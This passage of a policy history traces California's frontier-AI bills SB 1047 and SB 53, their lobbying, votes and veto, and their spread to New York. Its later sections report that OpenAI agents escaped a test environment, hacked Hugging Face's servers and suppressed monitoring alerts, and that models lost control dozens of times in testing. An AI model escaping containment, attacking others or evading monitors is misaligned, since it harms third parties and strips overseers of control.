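| **Safety standard** | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid that risk |
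| **Regulator** | A new Frontier Model Division that could charge fees | No division; a nine-member board would approve an existing agency's rules |
| **Yearly compliance statement** | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior executive, with no perjury clause |
| **Civil penalty for a first violation** | Up to 10 per cent of development costs, excluding labour | Up to 10 per cent of computing costs, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
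| **Fine-tuned models** | Covered above a computing threshold | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |
| **Third-party audits** | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Almost all of these changes favoured developers. The audits were an exception, since the final text brought them forward by two years.

The bill's new safety standard probably mattered most to lawyers. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. In their view, the amended bill mostly spelled out how to meet that duty. But tort law generally works after someone has suffered a loss, while SB 1047 would have required companies to plan and test beforehand.

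### The sponsors and their allies

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, supplied technical knowledge. It is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit co-founded by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hendrycks gave up his stake in another AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. Alexander puts the stake's value at about $20 million.

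Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by teenagers, had about a thousand members worldwide. Young people have more years ahead of them in which an AI catastrophe might happen, so they were about as close to future victims as the campaign could get, though they could testify only to their fears.

The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive group that wants more people to share in the benefits of AI. It contributed the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford to train large models. CalCompute had little to do with catastrophes, but it gave universities and the left a reason to care about the bill. The final text only set up a group to plan the cluster, and even that depended on later funding from the legislature.

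Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed the bill. In June, current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, warned in an open letter that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The Assembly committee's staff quoted the letter at the top of their analysis. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers asked Newsom to sign the bill. These employees had no injuries to describe, but they were harder to dismiss than professional advocates because they knew the work and were risking their careers.

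The performers' union SAG-AFTRA also joined the campaign for the bill. Its members had good reason to object to AI, because studios could copy their voices and faces, but SB 1047 did nothing about that. Alexander thought the union's first letter made it sound as if the union would support almost any bill against AI, though a later letter from performers dealt more directly with catastrophic risk. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, said that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk. The performers brought fame to the campaign but also made it look like a campaign against AI in general.

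### The opponents

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and other trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. It wanted national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, and noted that many of its members had already signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House.

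The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most conspicuous campaign against the bill. One of its partners, Anjney Midha, warned in a podcast that other states would copy it. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Their opposition made it somewhat easier politically for the governor, also a Democrat, to veto it.

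Some opponents claimed that large AI companies were behind the bill and wanted to shut out smaller rivals. Alexander makes the good point that three of the largest were fighting it. The theory was not absurd, since regulated firms have sometimes joined coalitions for regulation, but the firms that came to support this bill did so late.

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. After the August amendments, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The letter weakened the claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill's requirements. Musk endorsed the bill in a post that Pluribus News called tepid, and Alexander counts xAI as a supporter because of it. Musk's post mattered because he was well known for disliking regulation by Democrats.

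### Letters and polls

More than 150 organisations and individuals registered their opposition to the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to a tally in a Senate analysis reported by Pluribus News. The ratio shows which side had organised better in Sacramento, but it is weak evidence of public opinion because the tally counts a start-up with five employees the same as a union with more than a hundred thousand members. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill, said investors had activated a network of AI companies. An investor with stakes in dozens of start-ups can do this fairly easily.

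Poll results on the bill reversed depending on how the question was worded. In its poll, the California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models. It also told them that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out the orders of state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. Few small start-ups, if any, could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. The question included no argument in favour of the bill, and 28 per cent of respondents supported it while 46 per cent opposed it.

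Supporters then agreed with an opponent on fairer wording. Alexander reports that in the poll using this wording, Californians backed the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. This poll deserves more weight, but the difference between the two results suggests that most people were reacting to how the bill was described. Peter May's phrase "a policy without a public" still fits reasonably well, because the public approved of the bill when somebody explained it, but very few people outside the campaign would have noticed if it had failed.

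### Whether to act before proof

Opponents mainly objected that nobody had shown the danger to be real. Lofgren and her colleagues wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, and the Chamber of Progress dismissed the bill as science fiction. Supporters accepted that no catastrophe had happened, but pointed to signs that one was becoming possible. Anthropic, for example, said its work with experts in biological and cyber defence showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. If that was right, a legislature that waited for proof would not act until after an attack.

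The two sides also disagreed about how much harm the bill would do if the feared risks turned out not to be real. The Assembly committee's staff thought the duties were "not onerous", because they applied only to very expensive models and resembled what developers already claimed to do. Opponents worried most about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and change. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. The article did not mention that Li had founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz.

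Li's claim was wrong about the final text, which required a company to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But a better version of the objection still applied to the amended bill. The protocol had to explain how the developer assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and a company cannot take back weights it has published. Its lawyers might well advise it to stop publishing them. Start-ups that build on free models would then lose them, even though the bill did not regulate those start-ups.

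Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered the demand for proof after the veto. They do not say that evidence is unimportant. They argue that the available evidence is skewed, so a legislature that relies on it alone will neglect some dangers:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
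- Researchers study what they can measure, and a laboratory test often predicts social effects badly.
- Systems can look safe until they fail. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch in 1986 that destroyed it.
- The companies that a law would regulate carry out or pay for much of the research.

They add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests once tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence, and they compare quotations from those disputes with Lofgren's letter to show how similar the arguments sound.

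Their proposal depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what a developer may do with a system, and process regulation, which governs how the developer goes about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues argue that if officials know too little about a risk, the way to learn more is to make companies test, record and report, and that refusing such rules for lack of evidence keeps the evidence from appearing.

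Perhaps the best reply comes from an article that Casper and colleagues criticise, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. They want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for less committal measures on weaker evidence. That position is closer to Casper and colleagues' own than their criticism suggests. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 authors, including Li, had industry ties that the article did not list. Readers should know about those ties, but they do not make the reasoning wrong.

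Their case has other problems. Tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be dangerous, but the feared epidemic from recombinant DNA never came. The tobacco industry was also denying strong statistical evidence, available by 1965, that smoking caused cancer, whereas the opponents of SB 1047 were pointing out a lack of evidence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean little, because there are no past cases to check them against. If ignorance alone justified regulation, it would justify regulating any danger people could imagine.

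Still, biologists settled much of the DNA question by publishing studies of a bacterium that any laboratory could examine. AI companies keep many of their test results and near misses private, so comparable evidence is less likely to come out unless it is required. This is a fairly strong argument for most of SB 1047, whose process rules would have required protocols, test records, audits and incident reports. It is a much weaker argument for the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, under which a company could have lost a product because of a prediction.

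### How the bill passed

Secondary accounts disagree about the votes. Alexander gives 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists by name 48 Assembly members in favour and 16 against, and FastDemocracy's copy of the action log shows the same count.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
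| May 21 | Senate, first passage | 32 | 1 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Two Republicans voted yes in the Assembly, seven Democrats voted no, and 15 members did not vote. Opposition had grown over the summer, partly because members who had not voted on the bill earlier now voted no. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that the Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 0 in June, with three Republicans not voting. All three voted no in August, as did Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had supported the bill in committee. In the Senate appropriations committee in May, five Democrats had likewise voted yes, and Open States recorded neither of the two Republicans as voting yes or no.

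The bill's passage shows that a legislature will sometimes pass a law against an unproven catastrophe without hearing from a victim. The reasons this one did are less clear. The $100 million floor probably helped a good deal, because most members could assume that no company in their district would have to comply. Many state legislators also felt that they had waited too long to regulate social media and online privacy, and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. That regret may have had some of the effect that a victim's testimony usually has.

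Two other technology bills from the same session suggest that having an affected group is not enough to pass a bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan withdrew a bill against AI discrimination after the Senate cut it back severely. Josh Lowenthal shelved one that would have fined social media companies for harm to children, after amendments that closely followed Meta's recommendations. Both bills addressed harms that people could say they had suffered. But the discrimination bill, at least in its original form, would have applied to a great many businesses that use AI to make decisions, while SB 1047 would have applied to only a handful.

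Some members may also have voted yes because they expected a veto, which the head of the Chamber of Progress was already predicting in public. It is easier to vote for a bill that might never become law, but the roll call doesn't show how many members were relying on a veto.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought that there was no problem to solve or that California had no role in solving it. He did not mention open models.

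Newsom's main complaint was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by risk. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored it could give the public a false sense of security. He described the bill accurately. A model trained only on genetic data, for example, might help somebody design a pathogen and still cost far less than $100 million. Alexander says that nobody wanted a stricter law for small models and that Newsom had no plan to write one. He is right that opponents had demanded the opposite, and that the spring version covered some cheaper models until Wiener narrowed it. But computing thresholds do have critics, and Brink Lindsey's later study of early safety laws made a similar point about SB 1047. The practical argument for a threshold is that a company can calculate how much computing power it will use before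 training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was partly right, since the duties attached to the model and applied even if most customers used it to write emails. But the bill was about misuse and loss of control. A terrorist would not register as a high-risk user, and the same model that writes emails might also explain how to make a weapon.

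The bill's text gives less support to the governor's objection that it was not adaptable enough. It required a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year from 2027, although the agency could not lower the $100 million floor. The governor also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and the bill's test records and incident reports would have supplied some of that evidence.

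People who followed the bill closely have offered other explanations for the veto. One is concern for the state's economy. Newsom's veto message opened by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress had said the governor saw the industry as a "crown jewel". A governor gets far more of the blame than any single legislator if an industry leaves the state. Governors elsewhere seemed to feel the same pressure that year. Jared Polis of Colorado reluctantly signed a broad AI law, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut stopped one by threatening a veto.

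Alexander prefers to blame Newsom's wealthy allies for the veto. The investor Ron Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Newsom may have listened to him because Conway had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall election in 2021 and had rallied technology companies to his side. Alexander offers no evidence that this decided the veto, and he was writing for the side that had just lost.

Newsom may also have meant what he wrote. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month, which is consistent with preferring to regulate uses of AI. These motives could all have contributed to the veto, and the public record does not show how much each one mattered.

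Supporters had little chance of reversing the veto. An override needs 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. The governor alone stopped a bill that most legislators had supported, which fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about the executive's influence in Washington.

The supporters then argued about whom to work with next. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host sympathetic to their cause, asked whether they should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing one large AI bill. Ball urged them not to, and suggested dividing SB 1047 into smaller proposals on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. He thought a serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible. A broad alliance would have brought in people who could describe harms they had already suffered, but would also have given many more companies a reason to oppose the bill.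 Meanwhile, Newsom had named Li and other experts to advise the state on what rules to write.

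## California's SB 53, 2025: the narrower bill that became law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 requires much less of developers. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but they do not have to hire an outside auditor or be able to shut a model down. In autumn 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, Newsom began asking for several of the measures that Wiener had dropped.

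### The governor's working group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to lead a report on what the state should do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had attacked the bill in *Fortune*; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Reviewers of their draft ranged from Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, to Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe.

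The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025 and took no side on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk, outsiders can test the models, employees can speak up safely, and the state collects reports of things that go wrong. It did not recommend a shutdown requirement and said almost nothing about legal liability.

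Newsom had said that any California law must rest on empirical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues gave legislators an answer in the report, arguing that evidence-based policymaking "is not limited to data and observations of realized harms". Their example was that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion and nobody has a comparable theory of an AI catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that some experts thought the worst risks were decades away and others thought they might arrive within months.

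They also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of their field. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own publications. This supported the case for disclosure, but it also showed that some companies already disclosed a good deal without a law.

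The report gave legislators political cover largely because of who had commissioned and led it. A member accused of panicking over science fiction could point to a document that the governor had requested and a leading opponent of SB 1047 had helped produce. Newsom would also have found it awkward to reject a bill based on his own experts' advice. Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the report more closely, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025). Even the trade groups that wanted changes complained that the bill did not match the report well enough, so by September both sides were arguing about how to carry out the report's advice.

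Some supporters of regulation thought the report had done harm. David Evan Harris, who had reviewed the draft, and Jonathan Mehta Stein compared it to the studies that tobacco and oil companies once used to delay laws. They also objected, in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris 2025), that it had arrived more than halfway through the legislative year and would lead legislators to expect another veto if they tried again to pass liability rules. The comparison is unfair to the report's contents, which cite the history of tobacco as a reason to make companies disclose what they know. Their prediction about liability was accurate for 2025, since SB 53 created no liability for harm.

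### What SB 53 left out

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" in its September analysis. Its main provisions compare with those of SB 1047 as follows:

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability** | Duty of reasonable care; no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | No new liability for harm; a large developer must follow its own published framework |
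| **Audits** | Yearly, from 2026 | None; a large developer states how far it used outside evaluators |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| **Safety plan** | Protocol published before training | Framework reviewed every year, with changes explained within 30 days |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
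| **Whistleblowers** | Employees who report concerns about critical harm | Employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model is too dangerous, what they will do if it is, and how they protect the model from theft. It does not set how safe a model must be, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own rules. A company could therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, although it would have to publish the weaker promise and justify the change.

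Some duties apply to models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and lets the public report incidents.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 could miss a small but dangerous model, which was the weakness Newsom had criticised most in the earlier bill. It also reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue, a kind of test the working group had advised against. The law directs the Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Newsom probably minded the rough threshold less because the duties attached to it were lighter.

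### The amendments of September 2025

The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and the Assembly committee had approved the bill 10 to 0. Wiener nevertheless narrowed it again on September 5, about a week before the session ended. The committee's staff explained the changes only as a response to opponents' concerns, so the last column here is an inference from who gained:

| Subject | Earlier text | Text of September 5 | Who gained most |
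|---|---|---|---|
| **Audits** | Required from 2030 | Removed | Large developers |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million | $1 million | Large developers |
| **Revenue test for a large developer** | $100 million | $500 million | Growing AI companies and their investors |
| **Power to change who is covered** | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Developers wary of a regulator |
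| **Reportable incidents** | Some counted without any harm | Several of these counted only if harm resulted | All frontier developers |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees and contractors | Employees | Developers that hire outside testers |
| **Risk assessments of internal models** | Published | Confidential summaries for the state | Developers worried about trade secrets |
| **City and county rules** | Allowed | Preempted | Developers and trade groups that feared a patchwork |

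Other changes reassured particular companies. A fall in a firm's share price would not count as property damage, and a developer would not break the law by making a false statement that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Lawful federal activity no longer counted as a catastrophic risk, which probably mattered to developers that sell to federal agencies.

The lower penalty made enforcement much less threatening. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that the larger duties cover. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could impose a penalty.

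The trade groups also objected to the higher revenue test. They argued that small firms could build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek and quoting the working group's warning. The point was reasonable but odd coming from the Chamber, which had told Californians in a poll question a year earlier that SB 1047 might ruin small start-ups with fines.

In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The much stricter version in SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule in place of the state's only if the federal rule is at least as strict and addresses catastrophic risk.

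### Supporters and opponents

SB 53 drew far fewer organised opponents than SB 1047, which had more than 150. The committee's list for SB 53 has 56 entries in support, five opposed and four opposed unless amended. Three of the supporting entries are versions of the same group, Encode, and the staff warned that some groups may not have updated their positions after the late amendments. Even so, most of the start-ups and investors that had filled the 2024 opposition list were no longer listed as opponents.

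Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, as they had in 2024. Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, took the place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The other supporters fell into a few groups:

- AI safety organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research;
- labour, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and the service workers' union SEIU California;
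- parents' and children's groups, such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction;
- the University of California;
- a few companies, of which Anthropic was by far the most important.

The parents' groups mostly campaign about harm to children from phones and chatbots, which SB 53 did not address. Dean Ball, the policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, thought the bill was worth doing but would not calm most people's fears about AI. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he doubted that making AI companies disclose how they managed biological risks would lead the average American to trust them more. The campaign still had no large group of citizens who wanted this particular law.

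The listed opponents were mainly trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. None of the large developers was listed under its own name, but Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google all lobbied against the bill. They lobbied more quietly than in 2024, mostly in Wiener's office.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, and the committee quoted its letter at length as the argument in favour. The company had given SB 1047 only guarded support, but it urged the legislature to pass SB 53. It said the duties would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, which made it hard for rivals to claim they could not comply. Anthropic added that, without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes.

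The endorsement also helped Anthropic, since a law that matches a company's existing practice requires little change from it and may require more from less careful competitors. Tran gives the example of xAI, which critics had faulted for publishing little about its safety testing. For the same reason, Anthropic's support is weak evidence that the law would make anyone much safer. The endorsement's political effect is hard to measure, because the Senate had voted unanimously for an earlier version before the company took a position. It probably mattered more to Newsom, who had to judge whether signing the bill meant opposing his state's leading industry.

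Some people who had fought SB 1047 praised its successor, including Ball and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. SB 53 included whistleblower protection and transparency, two of the three measures that Ball had suggested pursuing separately after the veto.

### Laboratory employees

The whistleblower clause gave some employees of AI developers a personal reason to care about the bill. In May 2024 OpenAI had faced a backlash for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Legislators could see from the dispute that an identifiable group of people had something to lose.

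California already protected employees who reported a violation of the law. The working group pointed out that this leaves a gap, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53 deals with the gap by protecting employees who report a developer's activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so failing to follow a framework can itself be a violation that employees may report.

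An employee can take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The business groups objected that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for one industry, and that researchers often disagree in good faith about what is dangerous.

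The protection covers fewer people than many summaries suggest. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product might have to rely on the older laws. The September amendments removed contractors, including the outside testers whom companies hire to find dangerous behaviour, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the law as covering contractors. Their removal was a serious loss if, as Transformer argued, the state would depend almost entirely on an insider, without audits, to learn that a company had broken its promises.

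### CalCompute

SB 53 kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in SB 1047, and so gave university researchers a stake in the bill. The law calls for a 14-member group to plan the cluster, with four members from universities and national laboratories and three from unions. It also says the cluster should be part of the University of California if possible. The university and several unions backed the bill, though nothing shows that CalCompute was the reason.

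The law did not fund CalCompute. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the entire CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates funds, and the planning group dissolves once it delivers its report, due by January 1, 2027. It is unclear whether the 2026–27 state budget funded even the planning. In November 2026 the governor's advisers were proposing a new charge to fund the cluster, which suggests it still had no settled source of funding.

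CalCompute was therefore a much weaker incentive than the AIDS grants of 1990, under which every state could calculate its minimum payment in advance. It also created almost no opposition to the bill, since few people object to a plan for a computer the state may never build.

### The first year under the law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The first anonymised summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from January 1, 2027. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta, planning for enforcement, intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". No public enforcement action under SB 53 is known.

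The law's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that hackings of this kind fell below SB 53's high bar for reportable incidents. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. This gap was a direct result of the compromise, because the amendments of September 2025 had limited several categories of incident to those that did harm.

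One category of reportable incident does not require an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to defeat the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which might qualify. But the developer makes the first judgment about whether the risk has increased enough, and lawyers could easily disagree about that.

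On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

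Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Those remedies go far beyond a penalty of $1 million per violation, which may be why he chose the older laws. The court has not ruled on his allegations.

### The laws and proposals of 2026

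Newsom signed two more bills in 2026 that help create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The governor still needed another law to make frontier developers use these auditors.

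On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend one. He also asked how the state could require a "kill switch", a requirement he had vetoed in 2024, and how to make companies report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of a model. His four advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who had reviewed the 2025 report in draft.

Their recommendations came out on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe the main ones:

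- Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, against minimum standards set by the state.
- The state would license the auditors, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose.
- Developers would have to show that they could shut down a model, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours.
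- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.
- A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute.

The proposal to assign auditors addresses a problem that neither SB 1047 nor the early SB 53 solved. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to get more work. A licence that the state can withdraw gives auditors a reason to resist this pressure.

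Anthropic welcomed the report's discussion of independent evaluation in a statement from Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 working group and was now the company's chief global affairs officer. His move gives critics of industry influence an easy argument, though it does not show that the earlier advice was biased.

None of these recommendations is binding unless the legislature passes a bill. Members could introduce new bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiener has won a seat in Congress and will no longer be in the legislature to carry a bill.

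### What the narrowing gained and lost

The most obvious argument for narrowing the bill is that Newsom signed the narrower version. SB 53 also gave officials a law they could amend. When the 2026 incidents happened, California already had a legal definition of catastrophic risk, an office that received reports and a list of companies' written promises, so critics could point to the exact clause that had failed. James Q. Wilson expected this kind of shift, from arguing about whether government should act to arguing about how. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) also says that other states have copied the law.

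It is much harder to show that SB 53 produced the stronger proposals. Newsom changed his position after a series of alarming attacks, and he could have returned to the text of SB 1047 if no other law had existed. Public alarm about AI had also grown, and he was widely expected to run for president. SB 53 probably made the response faster and more precise, but the incidents were the main reason he changed his mind.

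Critics of the compromise say it removed the parts most likely to reduce risk. Transformer wrote that, without audits, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify". The case for SB 1047's audits, which would have begun in 2026, is strong. After the July attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, and an auditor might have noticed this earlier. The audits that Wiener removed from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so removing them did not affect these events. The narrower definition of an incident did more immediate damage, because the state lost an early warning that companies could easily have provided.

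Transformer suggested that judges and juries could use the published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care, since ordinary negligence law still applies to AI companies. But the recommendations that the governor's office announced in November 2026, more than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, do not include liability for catastrophic harm.

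## New York and Illinois, 2025–2026: how the California model spread

Within ten months of Governor Newsom signing SB 53, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws that share most of SB 53's definitions and duties. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill before California had finished its own, and Governor Kathy Hochul then rewrote it to resemble the California law. Illinois legislators began with the California model, added yearly third-party audits and passed the bill in less than three weeks.

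OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but both it and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president and several technology investors were funding a campaign to keep the legislator who wrote New York's law out of Congress.

### The RAISE Act in the legislature

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It passed on June 12, 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

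The bill covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for training. To reach developers such as China's DeepSeek, it also covered companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A developer had to write and publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 1047, the bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

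Gounardes asked parents whether they would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The comparison is easy to understand, but it assumes that the risk from AI is as well established as the risk of a car crash, which opponents disputed.

Letters to legislators favoured the bill by 73 to 6, according to San Francisco Public Press, whereas opponents had far outnumbered supporters on SB 1047. It also cites polls in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported the bill. Such polls deserve some caution, because results on SB 1047 reversed when the wording changed. Technology companies lobbied intensely against the bill at the last minute, according to City & State (2025). The Senate also passed a broader bill that year on AI discrimination and transparency, which died in the Assembly. As in California in 2024, the bill about catastrophes applied to far fewer companies and got further.

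### Six months on the governor's desk

New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, which leaves months to bargain over the changes she wants in return for signing it. Legislators make those changes in a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. No law requires them to pass it once she has signed the original, but according to MultiState (2025), no legislature has refused. Governor Hochul has used the procedure on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any earlier governor.

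The delay gave opponents a second chance, and they now had to persuade only the governor rather than 213 legislators. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in New York that year to oppose AI regulation. In the last weeks, the network sent New Yorkers text messages and bought online advertisements warning that the act would destroy jobs and stifle innovation. Gounardes mocked the messages as exaggerated.

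Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought her nearly $250,000. Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047, helped her raise money in San Francisco, as did the president of Tech:NYC, a trade group that had lobbied against the RAISE Act.

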